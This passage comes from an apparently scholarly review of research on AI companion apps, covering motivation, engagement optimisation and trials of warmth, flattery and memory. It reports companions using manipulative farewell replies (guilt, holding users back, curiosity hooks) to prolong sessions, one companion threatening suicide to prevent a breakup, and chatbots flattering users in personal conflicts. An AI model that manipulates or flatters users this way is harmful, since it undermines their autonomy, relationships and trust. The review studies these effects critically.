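The argument that companions offer easy satisfaction also assumes that people who get enough closeness from a companion stop looking for it elsewhere. However, *The Effects of Need Satisfaction and Dissatisfaction on Flourishing* (2019) reports that Sheldon and Gunz found unmet needs made people want the missing experience, but having a need well satisfied didn't make them want the experience less. A companion would therefore weaken the urge to see people only if it removed the feeling that something was missing.

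Bonding with an AI companion may not remove users' motivation to seek human company. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 British and American users into five groups by the kind of relationship they had with their AI. Group membership explained 34% of the variation in how well the AI met users' need for relatedness, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. On this evidence, users who feel much closer to their companion are only slightly less lonely, so most of their reason to seek out other people should remain. The 34% is probably inflated, because the researchers formed the groups partly by how bonded users felt and then compared them on how close and cared for they felt. The survey also can't show whether companions reduce loneliness or less lonely people bond with them more easily.

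Guilt and fear of loss could keep people chatting after they stop enjoying it. In this case, cognitive evaluation theory does predict an effect that critics worry about, because a person who stays to avoid feeling bad is acting under pressure. Knox and colleagues reprint a post by a Replika user who had begun to worry about what would happen to the companion if the user could no longer talk to it. They propose, as a hypothesis to test, that such a sense of duty reduces autonomy.

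Psychologists call guilt-driven motivation introjected, and *The Role of Videogame Micro-Transactions* (2024) cites research linking it to problem gaming. However, this motivation may be a consequence of disordered gaming. To test that possibility, Starzec, Zajas and colleagues (2026) followed 120 teenage gamers for three months in *Gratification vs. compensation*. They found that playing for fantasy or identity came before the symptoms. Games may be a poor guide to companions, because few games have a character who pleads with the player to stay.

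The premise that wanting outlasts liking is the closest to what people usually mean by addiction, but the reward experiments found the reverse. The gaming literature offers a little support for the premise. *From game engagement to craving responses* (2023) cites a study in which people with an obsessive passion for gaming enjoyed it less, but people who enjoy little to begin with might be more prone to obsessive play. In the survey by Weinstein and colleagues, none of the few people who met the full criteria for gaming disorder at the start still met them six months later, which doesn't look much like a lasting addiction.

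### Rewards for something that matters

The undermining effect directly predicts harm if the app rewards something the user already valued. For example, a girl who loves learning Spanish might practise with a companion character. If the company starts giving her affection points for each lesson and then stops, she may study less than she would have without the points. She would then have lost some of her motivation to learn Spanish, which matters more than an interest in chatting.

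Bardach and Murayama explain why the timing of such a reward could matter. Learning about a subject raises new questions and makes the next step easier, so interest can sustain itself once it starts. Points may help a bored student reach that stage, but a student already there may start to wonder whether she is studying for the points, which can interrupt the process. They acknowledge that there is little evidence yet for the first half of this account. They also describe research by Bitter and colleagues in which removing pay reduced intrinsic motivation but removing game elements such as points did not, although the difference was not statistically significant.

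The kind of reward may matter too. Bardach and Murayama discuss a theory that the more closely people associate an activity with its goal, the more they enjoy it for its own sake. On that theory, rewarding the girl with a character's secret in Spanish, which she can understand only because she did the lesson, should do less harm than rewarding her with coins.

This premise has the best experimental support of any, but it applies to few companion apps. One is XingYe, which rewards repeated chatting with points. Learning can also suffer without rewards if the chatbot does the work for the user. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), based on young adults' own accounts of depending on chatbots, links dependence to a decline in users' abilities.

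### Why companions might help

The best argument against expecting harm uses the same theory. People become more self-directed when somebody supports them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by building confidence. Chatbots can apparently provide some of that support. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review based on research into human relationships, concludes that chatbots can give responses people find appropriate and supportive, which can create feelings of connection and chances to grow. In education, *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) cites evidence that students who work with AI feel more autonomous and competent, but gain much less in relatedness.

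People with the closest bonds don't seem confused about what they are using, either. In Sahandi and Banks's survey, the most attached group rated usefulness as a motive at 6.95 out of 7, higher than any other group. Yet on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that the AI could have feelings. Someone who finds a companion useful without needing to believe it has feelings may well endorse relying on it, and so count as autonomous in Ryan and Deci's sense.

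Engagement optimisation could even benefit users under this argument. Peters and colleagues argue that products which satisfy people's needs are also more engaging. If so, a company that tries to maximise engagement should end up satisfying those needs, whether or not it cares about them.

This seems right about the conversation itself and probably explains some of the gains that Chai and Meta measured, but it is less convincing about the rest of a user's life. If a companion gives a shy man the confidence to join a walking group, he will spend some evenings there instead of talking to it, and training on conversation length will penalize that outcome. A user can also feel competent without being competent. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* notes that users often build their sense of competence through talking to the AI, without professional expertise behind it.

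### Five predictions

*AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* (2026) argues for measuring dependence separately from the amount of use, since heavy use may be productive or merely habitual. Testing each prediction below therefore requires measuring something besides hours of use, and testing most of them also requires random assignment.

1. **Users who lose points and daily rewards will chat less than users who never had them.** Researchers would give these features to a random half of new users, remove them after some months, and compare the two groups' visits and enjoyment for at least eight weeks. A drop that disappears within days would suggest a rest. If the formerly rewarded group chats more than the other, habit has probably outweighed any undermining.

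2. **Guilt at parting will lengthen sessions and make people feel less free.** Users would say at the start of a session when they mean to stop, and the app would randomly vary how the character says goodbye. The measurements are how far people overrun, and whether they say afterwards that they stayed because they wanted to.

3. **A warmer companion will reduce contact with other people mainly among users whose needs go unmet elsewhere.** Testing this means measuring need satisfaction offline before the trial, separately from satisfaction with the companion, then counting how often users call or meet friends. If companions build confidence instead, contact should rise in the same group.

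4. **Tuning for engagement will raise the urge to chat more than the enjoyment of it.** Users of a tuned and an untuned companion would rate how much they want to talk before each session and how much they liked it afterwards. The prediction fails if the gap between the two ratings grows no faster in the tuned group over several weeks.

5. **Points for an activity that people already enjoy will make them do less of it once the points stop.** For language practice, researchers would record interest beforehand and then track unrewarded practice, including practice outside the app. People who had little interest at the start should show no such loss, and some of them may practise more.

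## Single-session experiments with chatbots

One prediction above was that guilt at parting would lengthen sessions and make people feel less free. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) came close to testing whether it lengthens sessions in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They looked at how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye, then tested whether such replies keep people talking.

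Many people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewells appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. The share rose with conversation length and passed half in some of the longest conversations. A company can therefore tell from a goodbye that a user is about to leave, and the most engaged users say goodbye most often.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

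De Freitas and colleagues audited six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user saying goodbye, 200 times per app. Each time, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with a character before sending a line such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers then classified the replies.

In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a well-being product from a public benefit corporation, used none. With Flourish included, the rate would be 31%. Earlier versions of the paper gave a different figure, and its closing discussion still refers to "nearly half".

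The researchers found six tactics. Some replies used more than one, so the shares of manipulative replies add up to more than 100%:

- protesting that the user is leaving too soon (34%)
- implying that the user's departure hurts the character (21%)
- pressing the user to answer a question (20%)
- hinting at something the user will miss (16%)
- describing the character holding the user back, or refusing permission to leave (13%)
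- carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye (3%)

The audit can't show that engagement optimisation produced these replies. Chai openly tunes for engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. On Character.ai, users create the characters, and one written as a jealous boyfriend will object to being left regardless of how the company trained its model. De Freitas and colleagues draw no conclusion about the cause.

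### Staying after the goodbye

They then ran three preregistered experiments with 3,458 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then sent one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative lines taken from the audit. A button to end the conversation appeared, but people could stay for up to ten more minutes.

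In the last experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange from a fictional app that ended with one of the same manipulative lines or a neutral goodbye. They rated, from 0 to 100, how inclined they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the two experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages from the user | Further time (seconds) | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
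| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Holds the user back | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protests at leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative lines kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The most effective, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", produced the paper's headline figure, a 14-fold increase in messages. The multiple is so large because people who got an ordinary goodbye wrote almost nothing. People who got the most effective line sent between three and four more short messages and stayed less than a minute and a half longer.

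Jessie's claim to need the user, the line most likely to cause guilt, had the smallest effect. The results therefore give only modest support to the prediction that such lines lengthen sessions. De Freitas and colleagues didn't ask whether people felt less free.

The ordinary goodbye also gave people nothing to reply to. No group got a harmless question, such as whether they had plans for the evening, which most people would probably have answered. Part of the effect may therefore come from reopening the conversation, whether or not the message was manipulative.

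### Curiosity without enjoyment

To find out why people stayed, De Freitas and colleagues asked them how they had felt just after Jessie's reply, and ran a mediation analysis. This estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular feeling:

effect through a feeling = (how much the line raised the feeling) × (how much longer people stayed per point of that feeling)

Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five lines, but not why they stayed longer, which would fit with people sending short, irritated replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment helped explain why people stayed or wrote more.

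The second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with an ordinary goodbye. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment at about 57. Participants rated enjoyment by whether carrying on seemed likely to be fun, so the hint made them stay longer without expecting to enjoy it more. This is a small, short-lived case of people wanting to continue more without liking it more, a change in the direction that critics of companions fear.

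The evidence that curiosity made people stay is weaker. The researchers randomly assigned the lines but not curiosity itself, and people who felt curious also tended to expect enjoyment. In the second experiment, measured curiosity accounted for only six or seven seconds of the extra time. The hint's full effect there was probably more than a minute, since it was nearly as strong as in the first experiment. Measured curiosity therefore seems to explain perhaps a tenth of the effect.

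Politeness may explain some of the rest. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people replied to a manipulative line. About 43% of these people were polite, 31% were curious and 15% reacted badly. One person reassured Jessie after repeated pleas, and another offered to come back after eight that evening. Three quarters said again that they were leaving.

The risk of losing users depends on the tactic. Holding the user back raised the intention to quit by 28 points (*d* = 0.96) and claiming to need the user raised it by 24 (*d* = 0.80), but the hint didn't raise it. A company that tested replies for both session length and retention would probably drop the first two tactics and keep the hint. People rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, so they seem to have noticed the manipulation without wanting to quit because of it. Noticing may still offer some protection,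 because curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation if they perceive manipulative intent, according to a summary of the research from the HBS AI Institute (2026).

Participants gave these ratings while imagining an app they had never used. The researchers also made the neutral goodbye rather curt for this experiment ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have put some people off and hidden a small negative effect of the hint.

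### What a staged goodbye leaves out

These experiments are still the clearest evidence on whether a chatbot can weaken people's control over when they stop. Participants had said they were leaving before they saw the message that kept them chatting. The researchers assigned the messages at random and recorded what participants did next.

However, the researchers told participants when to say goodbye and gave them the words. Someone who was enjoying the chat may not have wanted to stop, in which case staying was no failure of control. The experiment could also understate the effect, since a paid participant with other things to do may be harder to keep chatting than a lonely person late at night. In the test proposed earlier, people would set their own stopping time. Researchers could also ask them the next day whether they were glad they had stayed.

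A single session also can't show what happens when the character does this every night. Users might learn to ignore the hint or close the app without saying goodbye, or they might find it harder to leave as they grow attached. The hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of chat, but neither is much like a relationship of several months. Guilt probably depends more on a relationship than curiosity does.

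Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Their companions coaxed them into talking for longer and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. Such a small group of volunteers can't show how common this is, but a 15-minute chat with an unfamiliar chatbot can't test how companions respond to a breakup, because there is no relationship to end.

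### Working alone after AI help

Other experiments tested whether using a chatbot reduces people's motivation for writing, arithmetic or reading. The chatbots were assistants rather than companions.

Wu and colleagues published four experiments with about 3,500 participants in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), they gave people everyday work tasks, such as drafting an email or writing a subordinate's performance review. People who used ChatGPT for the first task and then did the second alone reported an 11% fall in intrinsic motivation and a 20% rise in boredom. For a rating that started at 5 on a seven-point scale, an 11% fall would be about half a point. The percentages can't be converted to *d* without a standard deviation.

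The result resembles the undermining effect, but ChatGPT did some of the writing for people rather than rewarding them for it. Motivation was also self-reported, and in the reward experiments self-reports changed much less than behaviour.

A contrast effect seems more likely, in which the second task felt slow and dull because the first had been so easy. Lost practice seems a weaker explanation. People who let ChatGPT write the first piece had less chance to warm up, but writing one Facebook post is little preparation for writing a performance review, and lack of practice should make the second task more difficult rather than more boring.

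In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour instead. Online participants worked on fraction or reading problems. Half could get help from GPT-5, which already had the answers, until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers affected their pay, so how often they skipped is a rough measure of their willingness to try.

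| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI help / never had it | Skipped: after AI help / never had it | Effect on skipping (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 0.42 |

The first experiment has a flaw that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with GPT-5 could pass that test without knowing fractions, so the AI group kept more of its weaker members. When the researchers screened everyone beforehand, the effect on skipping shrank by more than half and was no longer clearly different from zero. A precision-weighted average of the second and third experiments gives a *d* of about 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.32.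 AI use probably does reduce persistence, but the effect looks small.

Lost practice could explain part of the fractions result, because the comparison group had just worked through eleven or twelve problems and seen the correct answer after each mistake. This is less convincing for reading, since few people get noticeably better at comprehension by answering five questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, a contrast effect, and that people who get help never find out what they could have done alone.

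The harm was greatest among the 61% of AI users in the second experiment who said they had mainly asked for answers. They skipped 13% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5%. The two groups had done about equally well at the start, but they chose how to use GPT-5, so the difference may partly reflect how much they cared about the task.

The biggest weakness of Liu and colleagues' study is that it tested people immediately after removing the help, on only three problems. Goswami's paid participants also did less maths immediately after their pay stopped, but recovered within minutes. A contrast effect might fade just as fast, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know how long theirs lasts.

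If contrast is the right explanation, something similar could happen with conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 592 people discuss a personal problem with either a chatbot that agreed with them or a neutral one. They then asked what it would be like to discuss the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. People who had talked to the agreeable chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (*d* = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). Both effects are small, and both concern what people expected, not whether they went on to have the conversation. (Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial, covered in the next section.)

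### Flattery in personal conflicts

The best-known experiments on flattery are about quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first checked how 11 language models responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

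In two experiments from a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 1,605 people imagined being one of these posters and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what the poster had done. In a third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. One version of the model had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other had instructions to treat them as unjustified and "morally unacceptable".

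On seven-point scales, people who talked to the approving version of GPT-4o felt 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were 0.61 points more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Effect sizes estimated from the confidence intervals are roughly 0.6 for feeling right, 0.3 for wanting to return and a little under 0.3 for repair. The effects on feeling right and on repair were larger in imagined quarrels than in real ones, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own lives.

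People's messages to the other person in the quarrel also reflected these attitudes. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

The main difficulty is that Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group for comparison, because in practice people often read neutral replies as approval. The difference between the two versions could therefore come from flattery making people stubborn, from criticism making them contrite, or from both. Also, people who feel more in the right are not always mistaken. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous quarrels in the live experiment, and some of the 800 participants had presumably behaved well.

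In a separate preregistered experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one and found no such harm. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person more, and they were no worse at seeing that person's side. This suggests that part of the effect in the earlier experiments came from the disapproving chatbot. It isn't a direct failure to replicate, though, because blame and perspective-taking are different from feeling right and wanting to apologise.

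Autonomy in the philosophical sense depends partly on whether people know what is influencing them. Participants called the flattering and critical versions of GPT-4o "objective" or "fair" about equally often. In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. They mistook agreement for the outside opinion that people asking for advice usually want.

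A follow-up, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), tested whether telling people about the flattery would help. It recruited 2,800 people and put different labels above a flattering chatbot. One label warned that the chatbot was sycophantic, and another added that sycophancy can harm relationships and well-being. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. A coherentist would count accepting a product after learning how it works as a sign of autonomy. The result complicates that view, since people can evidently know about an influence, think less of its source and still be moved by it.

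### Why the preference matters for training

Users' liking for flattery matters more because Chai, Meta and OpenAI have used quality ratings and return visits, or close substitutes for them, to train chatbots or choose between them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, though, the wish to return was only an intention that people stated after one conversation. People may also have preferred the flattering chatbot simply because the alternative told them they had behaved immorally.

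In a fairer test of preference, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots (one agreeable, one neutral and one that challenged them) and then choose one to continue with. Of the participants, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, mostly because they found it easy to talk to and felt that it understood them.

Training on a modest preference like this can give every user the same kind of chatbot. If a company can offer only one of the three chatbots and picks the one most people want to keep talking to, all of its users get the agreeable one, including the 45% who would have chosen one of the others. Software that chooses reply by reply, as Chai's did, can have the same effect, because even a slight preference for flattery may lead it to choose the flattering reply nearly every time.

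More flattery doesn't always make a reply seem warmer, though. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports an experiment in which people read replies, ranging from critical to extremely flattering, to conflicts at home and at work. They generally found mildly approving replies warmer than critical ones, but perceived warmth fell once the flattery became obvious. This would encourage companies to use subtle flattery, which users are less likely to notice. In relationship conflicts, however, perceived warmth rose again at the most flattering level, and people often discuss such conflicts with companions.

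## Randomised trials lasting several weeks

A single conversation can show which chatbot people prefer, but not whether they will still enjoy it a month later or miss it once it is gone. Kirk and colleagues ran a four-week trial to test whether liking a chatbot and wanting it diverge with repeated use. Of the 2,028 British adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation with a chatbot and 1,820 stayed until the last session.

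### A dial for warmth

The trial varied relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour that aims to form a social bond with the user. A relationship-seeking chatbot makes jokes, claims to have feelings and past experiences, confides in the user and expresses interest in the relationship. Researchers can request this behaviour in written instructions, but it is hard to vary in small steps that way, and users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead.

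A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers. Kirk and colleagues started with about 16,000 examples that paired a friendly reply with a formal one. From these they trained a further list of numbers, *v*. Adding *v* at one of the model's middle layers makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. A multiplier, λ, sets the dose:

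steered numbers = original numbers + λ*v*

The trial used five doses (λ), from −1 to +1. At zero, people talked to the ordinary version of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. Below, "warm" chatbots are those with a positive λ and "cold" chatbots are those with a negative λ.

A separate study with 297 people confirmed that chatbots seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. The steering was also hard to undo. When simulated users asked for a different style mid-conversation, strongly steered chatbots shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while chatbots given only written instructions shifted by about four points.

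However, the vector also increased sycophancy. The average score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. The warm chatbots probably flattered people more, so the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a dose, a type of topic (their own emotional life or UK policy) and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had one session and then answered a survey after about a month without the chatbot.

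### Less engaging, more missed

After the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Boredom with warmth would explain only about half of this change. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the nineteen further sessions, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points.

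Over the same month, people felt sadder each week about their conversations ending. Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it as their main measure of wanting. The table compares the warm chatbots with the cold ones on the main ratings, all from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Warm minus cold (points) |
|---|---|
| How much people liked the chatbot | +7.4 |
| How engaging it was | +5.4 |
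| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 |

The results in the last two rows may matter most outside the trial. People who spent a month with a warm chatbot said they were more likely to seek companionship from AI in general, but a single session had no such effect a month later. Emotional conversations raised this intention by 7.4 points, more than warmth did.

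Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week on average, while the feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. Both changes were faster with warmer chatbots. In a healthy friendship, people usually come to feel better understood even as the novelty wears off, so Kirk and colleagues see the two trends together as a warning sign.

Sadness at an ending is an imperfect measure of wanting. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, and someone can be a little sad on the last day of a holiday job without wanting to go back. The reliance measure includes a question closer to wanting, which asks whether people wished they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions. Warmth's effect on reliance was less than half as large as its effect on sadness.

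The trial also included one behavioural test. At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down and could either say goodbye to their chatbot or leave immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra pay. About 44% chose to do it, compared with 28% of people in the single-session trial. Moderately warm chatbots got the most goodbyes, but the coldest ones also got many, perhaps because people were curious how they would respond. On average, warm and cold chatbots didn't clearly differ. The behavioural evidence for attachment is therefore weaker than the evidence from the questionnaires.

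### Wanting more and liking less

Averages can't show whether the people who liked their chatbot less were the same people who missed it more. To find out, Kirk and colleagues estimated a trend in liking and a trend in separation distress for each participant, then sorted people by the direction of the two trends:

| | Separation distress rising | Separation distress falling |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rising | 44.8% | 12.7% |
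| Liking falling | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The 23.4% in the lower left have what Kirk and colleagues call signals of dependency formation. That sounds alarming, but the classification depends only on the direction of each trend, so a tiny fall in liking and a tiny rise in sadness are enough. Liking fell for 42.5% of people and sadness rose for 68.2%. If the two trends had nothing to do with each other, the share of people with both would be:

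0.425 × 0.682 ≈ 0.29

The actual share is lower, so liking and wanting mostly moved together. The 23% alone is not evidence that a quarter of the participants had started to become addicted.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. Kirk and colleagues express it as a number needed to harm, the number of people who must be exposed for one extra person to show the pattern:

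number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share of the exposed group − share of the comparison group)

Warm chatbots gave one extra case of the pattern per 20 people, compared with cold ones. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.32, this implies that about 26% of people with a warm chatbot had the pattern and about 21% of people with a cold one, so most people with the pattern would have had it anyway. A warm chatbot and emotional topics gave one extra case per 12 people, compared with a cold chatbot and politics, or roughly 26% against 18%. Emotional topics alone gave one extra case per 28 people, but the *p*-value of 0.037 comes from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.07.

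This is still the best support so far for the prediction that tuning raises people's urge to chat more than their enjoyment of it. Unlike people in the reward experiments, some participants grew more attached to something they liked less. The support is indirect because Kirk and colleagues set the chatbots' warmth by hand rather than training them to increase use. Part of the effect also comes from people coming to like the cold chatbots more, which moved those people out of the lower-left group.

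### Where training on ratings would lead

People liked and engaged with the chatbot most when it was moderately warm, and reacted less well to the warmest version. Their attachment and wish for future AI companionship also peaked at moderate warmth. A company that adjusted warmth to get the best ratings would therefore probably settle near the level that produces the most attachment, without aiming to.

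Products seem to be becoming more relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20). The median model from 2025 matched a λ of 0.27, about halfway between ordinary Llama and the milder of the two warm chatbots in the trial. The scores are a language model's judgements, and they can't show why the products became warmer.

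Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, the kind companies typically use for training, systematically overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking later. A company that relied on first conversations would have estimated warm chatbots' advantage in engagement at almost three times what it was a month later. But warm chatbots were still ahead on the twentieth day, so a company that waited a month would still have chosen them over cold ones.

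The error would matter more if warmth had a cost. Suppose a company knows that a warmer version flatters people more and will accept this only for a gain of at least 8 points in engagement. It would release the warmer version on the strength of first-day ratings and reject it on the strength of ratings from week four. (Using delayed ratings in training comes later.)

### No gain in health

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social ties, which Kirk and colleagues combined into scores for emotional and social health. Warm and cold chatbots had almost identical effects. The difference was −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 for social health (−0.04 to 0.13). These intervals rule out all but very small average differences, but they don't rule out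 serious harm to a few people, like the 2% in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

Warm chatbots improved people's mood during a conversation by 2.9 points more than cold ones, but the improvement shrank over the month and didn't lead to better health.

The topic made more difference than the warmth. People who discussed their emotional lives finished the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy (−0.09, interval −0.17 to −0.02). To find out whether discussing emotions did harm or discussing policy did good, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with the people who had only one session. The policy group's emotional health was 0.16 standard deviations better (0.08 to 0.25), and the emotional group's was about the same (−0.07 to 0.10). They suggest that emotional conversations with AI take up time that people could have spent on something better for them.

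That seems plausible but far from certain, because Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other. A month of short, paid daily tasks may have improved everyone's mood slightly, in which case emotional talk cancelled out the improvement. It also seems unlikely that arguing about government policy makes people calmer.

### What the trial didn't measure

The trial's questionnaires didn't measure intrinsic motivation for hobbies, learning or seeing friends. They also didn't measure how autonomous participants felt. The social-health score would reflect a large drop in contact with friends, but not a growing reluctance to call them.

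The trials also couldn't measure how much people would choose to chat, because participants were paid £12 an hour to chat on a fixed schedule. Commercial companions have no such schedule and can send notifications at any hour. Llama-3.1-70B was already behind the best models when the trials ran, between April and June 2025. Newer companions may well hold people's interest for longer, which would make the fall in liking a poor guide to current products.

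Finally, everyone in the four-week trial talked to a chatbot, so its results measure the effect of a chatbot's warmth but not the effect of chatting for a month. The cold chatbots were also colder than most products, so the difference in results between warm and cold chatbots probably overstates the effect a company could have by making a typical chatbot less warm.

### Voices, topics and memory

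In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice, which gave more expressive and emotionally responsive replies. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

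On average, people became slightly less lonely over the month and also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain either change, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

The engaging voice is close to a test of engagement design. People with that voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. But they were less emotionally dependent on it than people who typed, and slightly less lonely.

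That result is less reassuring than it looks, because Fang and colleagues adjusted it for the time people spent. In effect, they compared voice users and text users who had chatted for equally long. If an engaging voice does harm by keeping people talking, the adjustment removes that harm from the comparison. People who talked for longer did finish the month lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less, but they had chosen how long to talk, so this is a correlation. (The next section takes up evidence of that kind.)

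The two four-week trials also seem to disagree about personal conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed their emotional lives relied on the chatbot more, by 8.6 points, while Fang and colleagues found that people assigned personal topics were less emotionally dependent. This is probably due largely to their different comparison groups. Kirk and colleagues compared emotional topics with UK policy, which few people need to confide in someone about, while Fang and colleagues compared personal topics with a free choice of subject. People told to reflect on what they are grateful for may find it a chore, and those who can raise whatever is on their minds may find the chatbot more useful. The free-choice group also talked for the longest.

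In trials so far, memory has done little to make companions feel closer, although companies often promote it for that purpose. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, it had no effect on how engaging people found the chatbot or on their health, though it made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend (3 points). *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested memory more directly. Over five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot that either remembered earlier sessions, had a profile of them from a questionnaire, or had no information about them. How competent, useful and close people found the chatbot changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. Personalisation did change how people sought advice and what they shared.

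This fits the earlier guess that memory has little or no effect on interest in chatting, at least at first. It is weaker evidence on the worry that a companion becomes irreplaceable, because five days or even four weeks of talk create little shared history.

### Flattery and other people

Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to examining how a chatbot affects the rest of someone's life. They assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. The chatbot groups had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal matters, many of them decisions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship.

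Over the three weeks, users of the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 vs 5.70 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.20), though they spent just as much time with other people. They also had a weaker preference for taking personal problems to friends and family rather than to the chatbot (*d* = 0.19).

People became less satisfied with their social interactions but did not spend less time with others, which looks more like the contrast effect described earlier than displacement. In the contrast effect, a friend who listens imperfectly seems worse compared with a chatbot that always agrees. Ibrahim and colleagues found some support for this explanation. The fall in satisfaction was associated with a narrowing gap between how well people felt understood by the chatbot and by other people, but not with how well they felt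 the chatbot understood them. If people enjoy company less, they may eventually be less motivated to seek it, but three weeks was too short to tell.

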